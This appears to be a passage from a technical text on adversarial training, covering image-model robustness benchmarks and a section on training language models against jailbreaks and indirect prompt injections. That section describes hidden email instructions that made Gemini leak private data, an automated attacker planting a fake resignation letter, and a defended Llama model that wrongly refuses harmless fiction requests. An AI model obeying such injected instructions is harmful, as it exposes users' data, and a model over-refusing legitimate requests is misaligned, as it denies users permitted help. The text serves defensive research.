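The model is less accurate on unaltered inputs for as long as it is in use. Mądry and colleagues' network got 87.3% of unaltered pictures right, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models from RobustBench with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The average gap in accuracy was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and 8.5 points on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, at 4/255. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it was 17.5 points, or 14.0 counting only exact matches of design. For the weaker L2 attacks on CIFAR-10, it was 3.5 points.

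These averages include old models, and the best recent ones lose less. The current CIFAR-10 record holder classifies 93.68% of unaltered pictures correctly, though it needed hundreds of millions of synthetic pictures to do so. A developer deciding whether to accept the loss should compare the robust model with the best ordinary model they could deploy instead. On CIFAR-10, the best ordinary model scores 99.5%, so even the record holder makes more than twelve times as many mistakes on unaltered pictures.

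### Two ways training goes wrong

The version of the loop that needs the least compute uses a one-step attack, but the model can then lower its training loss without becoming robust. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) reports that the network's loss curved sharply near the training pictures. The gradient at each picture then pointed in a poor direction, so a single large step along it produced a weak attack. Even undefended models could easily classify the resulting pictures. Tramèr and colleagues compared this to the reward hacking that Amodei and colleagues had described.

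In measurements on ImageNet, a one-step attack on an ordinary network reached 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack reached. Against a network that had undergone one-step adversarial training, it reached only 7%. The gradients were larger on average after this training (0.17 compared with 0.10), so the network had not simply become less sensitive to small changes.

A developer can spot this failure by testing the model against other attacks. The model does well against one-step attacks but badly against multi-step ones, and attacks transferred from an undefended model may fool it more often than one-step attacks computed on the model itself. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained this way with large perturbation budgets had no resistance to multi-step attacks.

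Using more attack steps avoids the problem but takes more computation. Tramèr and colleagues kept one-step training but added attacks computed on other, fixed models, so the network being trained could not influence the strength of those attacks. Their model won the first round of a 2017 competition, but stronger transfer attacks later cut the accuracy of their most robust model to 22%. One-step training can also work if the attack starts from a random point and the developer tunes the step size and stops training early. RobustBench lists a 2020 model trained this way with a robust accuracy of 43.21%, close to the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues' larger network.

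The other failure can occur even with strong attacks. Rice, Wong and Kolter showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) that robust accuracy on test pictures often peaks partway through training and then falls, while on training pictures it keeps rising. The model is fitting the attacked training pictures in ways that don't carry over to new ones. Accuracy on unaltered test pictures may keep improving, so a developer who watches only that figure will miss the decline.

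To catch overfitting, the developer attacks a set of held-out pictures at regular intervals during training and keeps the version of the model that does best on them. Rice and colleagues found that stopping early made the basic method about as robust as newer ones such as TRADES. The RobustBench scores are consistent with this, at 53.42% for Rice's model and 53.08% for TRADES, although Rice's network was twice as wide. Very large synthetic datasets probably also help by limiting overfitting, because a model that sees most pictures only once has little chance to memorise them.

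### How well it now works on images

RobustBench makes its figures comparable by running AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, on every model. It adds results from adaptive attacks when someone supplies them. The table gives the lowest known figures for several CIFAR-10 models at a budget of 8/255.

| Model | Year | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 94.78% | 0.0% |
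| Mądry and colleagues | 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | 2019 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Extra data | 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 50 million synthetic pictures | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

A rival to the record holder scores 75.28% against the standard attacks but 73.10% against an attack adapted to its design. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists the best model at only 42.66% robust accuracy. Bunzel's July 2026 survey includes no CIFAR-10 model at this budget published after 2024, so either progress has slowed or fewer people are submitting models.

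The best model still misclassifies about a quarter of images under the kind of attack it was trained against. Other kinds of attack usually cause more errors.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated what more computation would buy by training networks of many sizes on datasets of many sizes and fitting the loss to a formula:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights in the network, D is the number of training pictures, and the other symbols are fitted constants (α and β here are unrelated to the step size and the TRADES setting). The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, but E stays the same however large they get. The data's quality affects both B and E.

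The formula was useful at ordinary scales. It indicated that the previous record holder was too large for its training budget, and a network with less than a third as many weights then beat it by about a point using the same computation. For much larger scales, the formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, hundreds of millions of times what the record took, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. An extrapolation this long could easily be off by a large factor, and it assumes that training methods stay as they are. It is still a strong reason to think that developers need better methods and can't rely on more computation alone.

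Faulty test pictures may explain part of the remaining error. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that their best model got wrong. Assuming they would have classified all the other pictures correctly, their average accuracy was also about 90%. Using their answers and those of the language model GPT-4, the team judged that 727 of the pictures were not adversarial examples, because they no longer clearly showed the original object, and some plainly showed a different one.

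Leaving out the spoiled pictures raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The corrected figure is somewhat too high, because nobody checked for spoiled pictures among those the model got right. Still, the correction suggests that 8/255 is already close to the largest sensible perturbation budget for pictures this small.

A later study, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, 2025), tested 36 vision models and found that ten times as much training data cut attack success by 3.2% on average, while a model ten times as large cut it by 13.4%. The tests used random noise, masks, inserted objects and changes of style, which are easier to withstand than attacks that use gradients to search for the worst change. Even so, the small effect of data is a reason not to expect robustness as a by-product of scale.

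### Training language models on attacks

Language models use the same basic idea, but the inner search is harder because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount such as 2/255, as a pixel value can. The simplest method is to collect jailbreaks that have worked, pair each with the answer the model should have given, and train on the pairs. The developer mixes in harmless requests so that the model doesn't learn to refuse too much. A fixed collection soon becomes less effective because the model changes during training but the prompts don't. The training loop for images avoids this problem by computing new attacks after every update. Developers of language models have therefore built automated attackers to keep supplying new jailbreaks.

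Google DeepMind gave a detailed account in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in something the model will read, such as an email. In the tests, the user asked Gemini to summarise an email or a calendar entry, and the hidden text told it to send the user's private information to the attacker. The developers built the training data in three steps:

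1. They wrote varied conversations in which the model used different tools and had access to invented private data.
2. They ran automated attacks to find hidden instructions that worked, and used these to generate thousands more.
3. They produced a safe answer to each attack by warning the model about disclosing private information, and kept only answers that ignored the attack and still did what the user had asked.

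They then trained Gemini 2.5 on the attacked conversations and safe answers, and also used reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour without needing an example answer to copy. The training included the email tool but not the calendar tool. The table shows how often three automated attacks obtained a passport number. Each attack could adapt to the model it targeted. TAP and Actor Critic write ordinary language, while Beam Search looks for strings of random characters and word fragments.

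| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Attack success fell by about 47 percentage points on average. Random strings almost stopped working, even with the tool left out of training, but TAP attacks on the calendar tool still nearly always succeeded. A set of older attacks built against Gemini 2.0 worked 92% of the time on that model and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The developers noted that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had tested it only with those older attacks.

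The comparison is not controlled, because Gemini 2.5 differs from Gemini 2.0 in much more than this training. The developers suspect that Gemini 2.5 was easier to attack with ordinary language because it follows instructions better. If so, the training may have helped more than the table suggests. The developers also reported no loss of general ability, citing the model's high score on a public leaderboard, but it might have scored even higher without the training.

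OpenAI has automated the attacker further. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to train one language model to attack another that operates a web browser. The attacker proposes a hidden instruction, uses a simulator to see the browser model's reasoning and how it would react, and revises the instruction several times before settling on one. In one case, it planted an email that led the browser model to send the user's boss a resignation letter when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then retrained the browser model, concentrating on attacks that still worked, but gave no success rates.

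OpenAI uses a later attacker, called GPT-Red, to generate attacks while its models are still training. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) reported that GPT-Red learned through self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which models improve by competing with each other. According to The Hacker News (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol had one-sixth as many failures on a test of direct prompt injections as GPT-5.5, OpenAI's leading model four months earlier.

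*OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) reported that by August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol was failing on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks. GPT-Red also helped to train the model, so this figure is weak evidence of how well the model resists attackers with other methods. Attacks hidden in content that the model processed as an agent succeeded 3.77% of the time on average. At that rate, an attacker with 20 independent tries would have a 54% chance of at least one success.

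Willison (2026), an outside developer, considered a case in which 6,000 prompt injection attempts all failed. He thought this kind of training makes such attacks much harder, but still advised against using a model anywhere a successful attack could do irreversible damage. Even if the attempts had been independent, 6,000 failures would only rule out a success rate above about one in 2,000, and only for attackers using the same methods.

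## How the trained model fares against attacks it never saw

An attacker can use a kind of attack that the model never trained on. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, give the example of online advertisers, who alter the pixels of their adverts to defeat ad blockers trained on the previous generation of adverts. Testers can estimate how well a model will resist such attacks by leaving some kinds of attack out of its training and then testing it on them.

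### Holding attacks back

1. Choose the attacks to train on, and set aside several others that alter inputs in different ways. Nobody may use these to train the model or to choose its settings.
2. Run each held-out attack at several strengths, from one that barely lowers accuracy to one that defeats nearly any model or leaves people unsure what the picture shows.
3. For each held-out attack, train a second model on that very attack and test it at the same strengths.
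4. Compare the first model's accuracy with the second's.

The second model indicates roughly how much protection was possible. For example, 20% accuracy under an attack that adds snow to pictures is poor if training on snow would have given 60%, but good if it would have given 25%.

Testing at several attack strengths is necessary because a weak attack can make any model look good. Kang and colleagues tested a model trained on L2 attacks against an attack that warps the image. The model seemed to resist small warps well, but its accuracy collapsed when the warps grew.

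### Forty-eight models and eight attacks

Kang and colleagues built a benchmark on this plan and called it ImageNet-UA. They used ImageNet-100, which keeps 100 of ImageNet's classes, and trained 48 copies of the classifier ResNet-50 against eight attacks at various strengths. L-infinity and L2 attacks were the ones a developer might train on. The other six stood in for the unseen attacks:

- L1 limits the sum of all the changes, so the attacker can alter a few values a lot.
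- Elastic warps the picture.
- JPEG alters the compressed form in which JPEG files store a picture.
- Fog and Snow add weather.
- Gabor overlays a striped kind of noise.

Each attack uses gradients to search for the most harmful version of its distortion. Random fog or snow had little effect on the classifiers. Snowflakes found by the search caused more errors than random ones, even though they were fainter.

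The score for one attack A compares the model's accuracy at six strengths, ε₁ to ε₆, with the best accuracy that training on A achieved at each strength. Kang and colleagues call the second figure adversarial training accuracy, or ATA, and the score itself UAR:

UAR(A) = 100 × [Acc(A, ε₁) + … + Acc(A, ε₆)] / [ATA(A, ε₁) + … + ATA(A, ε₆)]

For L-infinity, the six strengths run from 1 to 32 brightness steps, and the ATA values are 84.6, 82.1, 76.2, 66.9, 40.1 and 12.9, an average of 60.5%. A model that averages half of that scores 50, so a UAR is not a percentage of pictures. The summary score, mUAR, is the plain average over the six held-out attacks:

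mUAR = [UAR(L1) + UAR(Elastic) + UAR(JPEG) + UAR(Fog) + UAR(Snow) + UAR(Gabor)] / 6

The table gives the results for ordinary training, for L-infinity training at six budgets, and for the best L2 and joint models.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Score on L-infinity | Score on L2 | Score on unseen attacks (mUAR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, ε = 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 54.2 | 30.7 |
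| L-infinity, ε = 2 | 85.5% | 59.8 | 64.4 | 36.9 |
| L-infinity, ε = 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, ε = 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| L-infinity, ε = 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity, ε = 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, ε = 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| L-infinity 16 and L2 4,800 jointly | 68.4% | 81.5 | 87.9 | 50.9 |

Up to a budget of 4, stronger L-infinity training helps against every attack. Beyond 8, the L-infinity score keeps rising for a while, but the score on unseen attacks falls, and by 32 the unseen-attack score is almost back to its level at 1. A developer who tested only with L-infinity attacks would have picked the model trained at 16, which does worse on unseen attacks than the model trained at 4 and is 9.4 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures.

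A general loss of accuracy at recognising pictures might explain some of the decline, but it can't explain all of it. As the budget rose from 4 to 32, accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by about 16% in relative terms, while the unseen score fell by about 25%. The strongest L2 model, with a budget of 4,800, classified even fewer unaltered pictures correctly (68.3%) but still scored 50.5 on unseen attacks. Kang and colleagues concluded that training had fitted the L-infinity models to L-infinity changes and made them less robust to other kinds.

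L2 training is also the best evidence that protection carries over to some extent. It raised the unseen score from 14.0 to 50.7. Except for Fog, it helped substantially against every held-out attack, including warping and snow, which look nothing like an L2 change. But for each attack some model in the study scored above 80, and often above 90, so L2 training closed only about half the gap between an undefended model and one prepared for the attack.

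Training on both L-infinity and L2 attacks barely helped. At each step, Kang and colleagues computed both attacks on a picture and trained on whichever gave the higher loss, which took twice the computation of L2 training and raised the unseen score by 0.2. Other pairings lowered scores. A model trained only on L1 attacks, with a budget of 153,000, scored 81 on L1 and 54 on L-infinity. Adding L-infinity attacks to the training at the same L1 budget reduced those scores to 72 and 51.

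Some protection came without adversarial training. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of altered versions of each picture, raised an ordinary ResNet-50's score against unseen attacks from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its accuracy on unaltered pictures. Training a larger network on about a billion images gave a smaller gain, from 13.4 to 19.0.

### The enlarged benchmark

A later version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, moved to the full ImageNet and offered 19 attacks. The main test uses eight of them, including overlaid wood grain, coloured polygons and blocks of blurred pixels. The score is now the average robust accuracy over those eight attacks at a medium strength, and the team checked with people that the pictures remained recognisable at that strength.

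An ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 1.6% accuracy against the unseen attacks. L-infinity training with a budget of 8/255 raised this to 10.0%, and L2 training raised it to 13.9%, but both lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by about 20 points. The L-infinity model's accuracy also varied widely by attack, with 23.9% under the wood-grain attack but only 0.7% under the polygon attack.

The higher scores came from newer networks. DINOv2, a large vision model that learned from photographs without labels, scored 27.7% on unseen attacks with no adversarial training. ConvNeXt-V2-large scored 19.2%, although its accuracy under a 4/255 L-infinity attack was zero. A vision transformer trained on L-infinity attacks scored 25.8% on unseen attacks and 57.1% under L-infinity. Across all the models, the unseen-attack and L-infinity scores are correlated, but ranking the models by L-infinity score would put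 DINOv2 far below models that it beats on unseen attacks.

Combining methods also helped. On CIFAR-10, Kaufmann and colleagues added PixMix, which blends training pictures with other images, to L-infinity training with a budget of 4/255. This raised the score against unseen attacks from 37.3% to 45.1% and accuracy on unaltered pictures from 89.3% to 91.4%.

All these scores are averages, which suits a developer who expects a mixture of attacks, but a determined attacker will look for the attack that works best.

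### Each defence against each attack

The table shows how that choice affects the robustness of ResNet-50 models trained on CIFAR-10. Each row is a model trained on one kind of attack, and each column is an attack it was tested against. The perturbation budgets are 8/255 for L-infinity and 1 for L2. Recolouring shifts the colours of the whole image. In the last column, the attacker may use whichever of the four attacks works on a given image.

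| Trained on | Unaltered | L-infinity | L2 | Warping | Recolouring | Any of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary) | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% |
| L2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% |
| Warping | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% | 5.1% | 0.0% |
| Recolouring | 93.4% | 8.5% | 3.9% | 0.0% | 65.0% | 0.0% |

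The model trained on L-infinity attacks is 40% as accurate under L2 attacks as a model trained on L2 attacks. The same comparison gives 9% for warping and 84% for recolouring. Although training on L-infinity attacks helps a great deal against recolouring, training on recolouring helps little against L-infinity attacks.

When the attacker can choose the attack for each picture, the L-infinity model classifies 1.0% of pictures correctly. This is lower than its accuracy under the worst single attack because it misclassifies some pictures under an L2 attack that it gets right after warping, and vice versa.

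### Why protection stops at the edge of the training set

The training loss doesn't include changes outside S, the set that the threat model allows, so training doesn't reward the model for resisting them. If the model can lower its loss with a defence that works only inside S, training will produce that defence as readily as one that works everywhere.

A linear classifier with 100 input values shows how this can happen. Suppose two versions classify ordinary examples equally well, and a typical example clears the threshold by 0.5. Version A gives every value a weight of 0.1, while version B gives one value a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0.

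- If the attacker may change every value by up to 0.1, the worst case moves A's score by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, which is enough to change the answer. It moves B's score by only 0.1.
- If the attacker may instead change a single value by up to 1, the worst case moves A's score by 0.1 and B's by 1.

Adversarial training on small changes across the whole input will therefore favour B, even though B is the worse choice against the other attack. More training on the same attacks would not help, because B already resists them.

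Ilyas and colleagues' account of useful but fragile features leads to the same conclusion, because whether a feature is robust depends on which changes the attacker may make. L-infinity training teaches a network to stop relying on patterns that a small change to every pixel can reverse, but it may still rely on patterns that a slight warp of the image can reverse.

How far protection carries over should then depend on how much the unseen attack has in common with S. The results for L2 training fit this. On ImageNet-100's 150,528 values, an L2 budget of 2,400 allows every value to change by up to about 6 brightness steps, so it covers most of what an L-infinity budget of 8 allows. It also lets the attacker turn 88 values from black to white, which is far beyond any L-infinity budget in the study. The overlap between the two budgets is probably why the L2 model does nearly as well on L-infinity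 attacks as models trained on them, and why adding L-infinity attacks to its training helped so little.

### A condition under which protection should carry over

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, turned this dependence into a bound. They split a classifier into a feature extractor h, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a top part, which turns those numbers into an answer. The developer trains on a set of changes S, and the attacker uses a larger set T that contains S. The variation of h over a set N measures how far apart an attacker can push the features of two altered versions of the same picture:

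V(h, N) = average over pictures x of [ max over x₁, x₂ in N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ]

The bound is then

loss under T − loss under S ≤ ρ × σ × V(h, T)

where ρ limits how fast the loss can change with the classifier's output, and σ limits how fast the output can change with the features. The argument is short. The unaltered picture belongs to both sets, so the loss under S is at least the loss on the unaltered picture. The worst picture in T has features that differ from the unaltered picture's by no more than the variation, and ρ and σ convert that difference into a limit on the extra loss.

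Protection carries over if the unseen attack T cannot move the model's features much. A developer who does not know T cannot measure this directly, so Dai and colleagues look for an expansion function s that bounds the variation under T using the variation under the known attack S. The function must satisfy V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)) for every feature extractor h under consideration, and it must shrink to zero as V(h, S) does. If such a function exists, the developer can tighten the bound by reducing the variation under S.

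For linear classifiers like A and B, such a function exists. Let S be the set of small changes everywhere, and let T be S plus the single-value changes. The largest weight can't exceed the sum of all the weights' sizes, so the variation under T is at most ten times the variation under S. B reaches that limit, with a variation of 2 under T and 0.2 under S. A's variation is 2 under both sets, so the bound overestimates its variation under T by a factor of ten.

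No expansion function exists for ordinary training, where S contains only the unaltered picture, because every model then has zero variation under S, whatever its variation under T. Dai and colleagues proved that an expansion function exists for suitable linear feature extractors under L-infinity or L2 attacks. For deep networks they have only measurements. Across 315 saved versions of a ResNet-18 for each training attack, a line with a fairly small slope bounded the variation under larger or additional L-infinity and L2 attacks. They warn that the bound can be quite loose and that nobody has shown that an expansion function exists for neural networks.

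The bound suggests adding a penalty for variation under S to the usual training objective. Dai and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with attackers who could use either the training attack or a new one. For a ResNet-18 trained on L-infinity attacks, accuracy when warping was the new attack rose from 4.4% to 18.6%, and accuracy under the training attack rose slightly, from 47.5% to 48.8%. Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 82.8% to 72.9%. The trade-off was much better with L2 training, where accuracy when warping was the new attack rose from 0.8% to 34.4% and accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by only 3.3 points. Reducing variation under a known attack can therefore help against an unknown one, but even the L2-trained model still misclassified about two-thirds of pictures when warping was the new attack.

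### Jailbreaks held out of training

Language models can fail against unseen attacks because of what *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) called mismatched generalisation. A language model learns from an enormous range of text, while its safety training covers far fewer kinds of request. It can therefore understand and answer a harmful request in a form that its safety training never covered.

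Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argue that developers have concentrated on finding the worst change to each training example and neglected how varied the examples are. As a result, a model may refuse an elaborate computer-optimised attack but answer a plain rewording or translation of the same request. The main difficulty with images is that S is too narrow, while language models also have the problem that a few thousand training prompts don't cover most of the ways of asking for something.

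In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested whether training Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to refuse one set of attacks would protect it against others. They used reinforcement learning to train an attacker to rewrite harmful requests, without giving it examples of known jailbreaks. They then trained Llama to refuse about 800 rewrites that had worked, and attacked it with five families of jailbreak not used in the training. These attacks used 100 harmful requests each from BeaverTails and JailbreakBench. Another model scored each answer from 0, for a refusal, to 1, for a specific and convincing harmful answer.

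| Held-out family | BeaverTails, before | BeaverTails, after | JailbreakBench, before | JailbreakBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.629 | 0.451 | 0.705 | 0.565 |
| TAP | 0.575 | 0.310 | 0.501 | 0.229 |
| AutoDAN | 0.618 | 0.304 | 0.509 | 0.128 |
| PAP | 0.472 | 0.241 | 0.646 | 0.298 |
| Translation | 0.091 | 0.079 | 0.040 | 0.115 |

The average score fell by 43.2%. To test whether the choice of training attacks mattered, Markasserithodi and colleagues repeated the procedure with successful PAIR prompts instead of their own attacker's rewrites. The score on PAIR fell sharply, but the score on the more distant families fell much less, and the average reduction was 28.6%. That average should include PAIR, which was no longer an unseen attack, because the evaluation was otherwise the same. The breadth of the training attacks therefore seems to matter a good deal. Further rounds of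 attack and training raised the average reduction to 76% by the third round.

The five "held-out" families may be less new to the model than the label suggests. The attacker had rediscovered framings that many known jailbreaks share, such as fiction and role play, and Markasserithodi and colleagues attribute the wide protection to this overlap. PAIR, which revises its prompts after each refusal, remained the strongest of the five. On JailbreakBench, the model refused 11% of PAIR's prompts both before and after the training, although its answers became less useful to an attacker. Stored PAIR prompts that had worked on other models succeeded 0% of the time, so testing only with old attacks would have been misleading, as with Gemini.

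The training also made the model less useful, by an amount that varied widely between tests. The model refused none of 100 ordinary requests, but it answered only 44.4% of 250 safe requests designed to resemble unsafe ones, and only 8% of harmless questions set in games or stories. It had learned to treat fiction itself as a warning sign, which stops many jailbreaks but also blocks many harmless requests from novelists. Its score on a general test of conversation fell from 7.42 to 5.50.

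Other defences seem to depend less on the training attacks. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes one that selects a few of a model's attention heads, the parts that combine information from different words, and adjusts their strength. After training on plain harmful requests with no jailbreaks, the defended model rejected 96.44% of attacks on average, compared with 96.58% after training on three attack families. It also refused about 10% of the safe requests in a test of over-refusal. The results may differ from *CHASE*'s because a method that can adjust only a few parts has less room to fit the details of its training attacks. The *AttentionSwitch* result is serious evidence against the idea that a model must see jailbreaks to resist them, though an average can hide an attack family that still works.

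A trained model also handles new requests more easily than new kinds of attack. *SoK* (2026) reports that when two older models were trained on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, attack success fell by 27.9% on HarmBench and by 26.1% on a new dataset. Nearly all of the benefit carried over to the new dataset, but such a result tells us little about how a model would fare against a new attack method.

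### Detectors trained on known attacks

Separate models that flag attacks also do worse on types of attack they never saw in training, and the usual test, on a random sample of the data, can hide this completely. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026), a detector scored 100.0% on a random tenth of the data, but 70.1% of those test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. Accuracy fell to 75.5% in a test that withheld three types of attack from training.

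In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) found a similar problem with activation probes, small classifiers that read the protected model's internal activations. Fomin trained each probe on all but one of 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts, then tested it on the one left out. Fomin measured performance by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random attack higher than a random harmless prompt. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets and 0.912 on datasets left out of training, so it misranked about 22 times as many pairs. Across four language models, AUC was 8.0 to 16.5 points lower on the left-out datasets.

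The likely reason is that many of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless prompts, so a probe could do well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. A classifier trained to name the dataset was right 96.6% of the time. Fomin tried several standard remedies, including adversarial training and reweighting the examples, but none closed the gap.

Detectors lose less performance on withheld attacks when those attacks resemble the ones in the training data. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) withheld one type of jailbreak at a time from the training of a detector that caught 98.3% of jailbreaks of known types. It caught every prompt from two withheld types that closely resembled types in the training data, and 92% of prompts from the type least like the rest. These results may somewhat overstate how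 well the detector handles new types. A classifier with an accuracy of just over 80% had sorted most of the jailbreaks into types, so some prompts of a withheld type had probably stayed in the training data. The difference was sharper in *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025), where a detector trained on one attack recognised another of the same general type but failed on a different type.

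The garden-centre chatbot's threat model requires at least two held-out attacks. A reworded version of a familiar jailbreak would technically count as one, but testing with it would show very little about how the chatbot handles unfamiliar attacks.

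## Training on more kinds of attack, and retraining as new ones appear

A developer who finds that a model fails against warped pictures can add warped pictures to its training. The developer can also look for a training method that covers many attacks without listing them, or accept that some attacks will get through and plan to repair the model quickly. Each approach protects against attacks close to those the developer prepared for, but none has yet held up against an attacker who searches for the weakest point.

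### Several attacks at once

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, described two ways to train on several attacks. Both create an adversarial version of each training picture for every kind of attack. Average-loss training lowers the model's average loss across these versions. Worst-loss training, which Kang and colleagues also used, lowers only the highest loss among them.

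They tested both methods on CIFAR-10 with L-infinity and L1 attacks. A model trained only on L-infinity attacks classified 71.0% of pictures correctly under those attacks, but only 16.4% when the attacker could use either kind. A model trained only on L1 attacks scored 66.2% under L1. If the two kinds of training did not conflict, a single model could reach up to 66.2%, the lower of the two scores, against an attacker who could use either kind. Worst-loss training reached 61.1% and average-loss training 59.4%.

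Some conflict may be unavoidable, and Tramèr and Boneh proved that it is for one simple kind of data. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1, one strong input value and many weak ones. The strong value, x₀, equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise. Each weak value follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

Suppose there are 100 weak values, η is 0.2 and p₀ is 0.95. A classifier that looks only at x₀ is right 95% of the time. A classifier that adds up the weak values is right about 98% of the time, because the sum has a mean of 20y and a standard deviation of 10. Two attackers then try to fool them:

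- The L-infinity attacker may change every value by 2η, or 0.4. This is too little to reverse x₀, so the first classifier still scores 95%. But it can shift the sum of the weak values by 40, and the second classifier falls to 2%.
- The L1 attacker may make changes that add up to 2. This is just enough to turn x₀ from +1 to −1, so the first classifier falls to 0%. It shifts the sum by only 2, and the second classifier still scores 96%.

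Averaged over the two attacks, both classifiers score just under 50%, and no classifier can score above 50%. Suppose the L-infinity attacker takes examples labelled +1 and lowers every weak value by 0.4, while the L1 attacker takes examples labelled −1 and flips the sign of x₀. Both end up with examples in which x₀ is usually +1 and the weak values average −0.2. The two groups are statistically identical but have opposite correct answers, so a classifier's accuracies on them must add up to 100%, which averages to 50%. The same holds with the labels swapped.

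Real pictures are much more complicated than this, as Tramèr and Boneh acknowledged, and a loss of five points on CIFAR-10 is far from total exclusion. They found a worse failure when they trained a model on handwritten digits with L-infinity, L1 and L2 attacks together. The model learned to ignore any pixel value below a threshold, which stops small L-infinity changes. But the threshold also removed the gradients that the L1 and L2 attacks relied on, so the model was trained against only weak versions of them. Attacks that don't use gradients then cut the model's accuracy to about 50%.

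An attacker can also combine different kinds of attack. A CIFAR-10 model trained on both L-infinity noise and small rotations and shifts was 65.7% accurate when the attacker had to choose one of them for each picture, but only 56.0% accurate when the attacker could combine weaker versions of both.

The time needed to compute every attack grows in proportion to the number of attacks. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, trained CIFAR-10 models on L2, L-infinity, warping and recolouring attacks. Worst-loss training took 61 hours, compared with about 9 for L2 alone, and reached 37.4% accuracy when the attacker could choose among the four. Average-loss training took 52 hours and reached 30.4%. Picking one attack at random for each batch took 13 hours and reached 30.8%, so average-loss training took four times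 as long here without improving accuracy.

Training on more kinds of attack usually helps. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) reports that leaving any one attack out of training made detectors of faked images easier to fool. But *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) describes the gains from training on several threats as still limited, along with those from new loss functions, larger models and ensembles. Kang and colleagues' joint training on ImageNet-100 also showed that adding a second attack to training may do almost nothing against a third kind.

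### Training against any change a person would miss

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tried to avoid listing attacks by training against every change too slight for a person to notice. Nobody can calculate exactly what a person will notice, so they used an approximation called LPIPS. It runs both pictures through a neural network, scales the activations at each layer, and takes the straight-line distance between the two resulting lists of numbers:

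d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖

Here φ(x) is the list for picture x. When Laidlaw and colleagues asked online workers to judge seven kinds of adversarial change, the distance agreed well with the workers' answers.

This budget is harder to enforce than a limit on each pixel, because the distance itself depends on a network. Their strongest attack therefore replaces the limit with a penalty and searches for the picture x′ that maximises

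L(f(x′), y) − λ × max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

The penalty is zero within the budget and grows with the distance beyond it. The attack adjusts λ until the result is within the budget. Perceptual adversarial training uses a faster version of this attack in the ordinary training loop.

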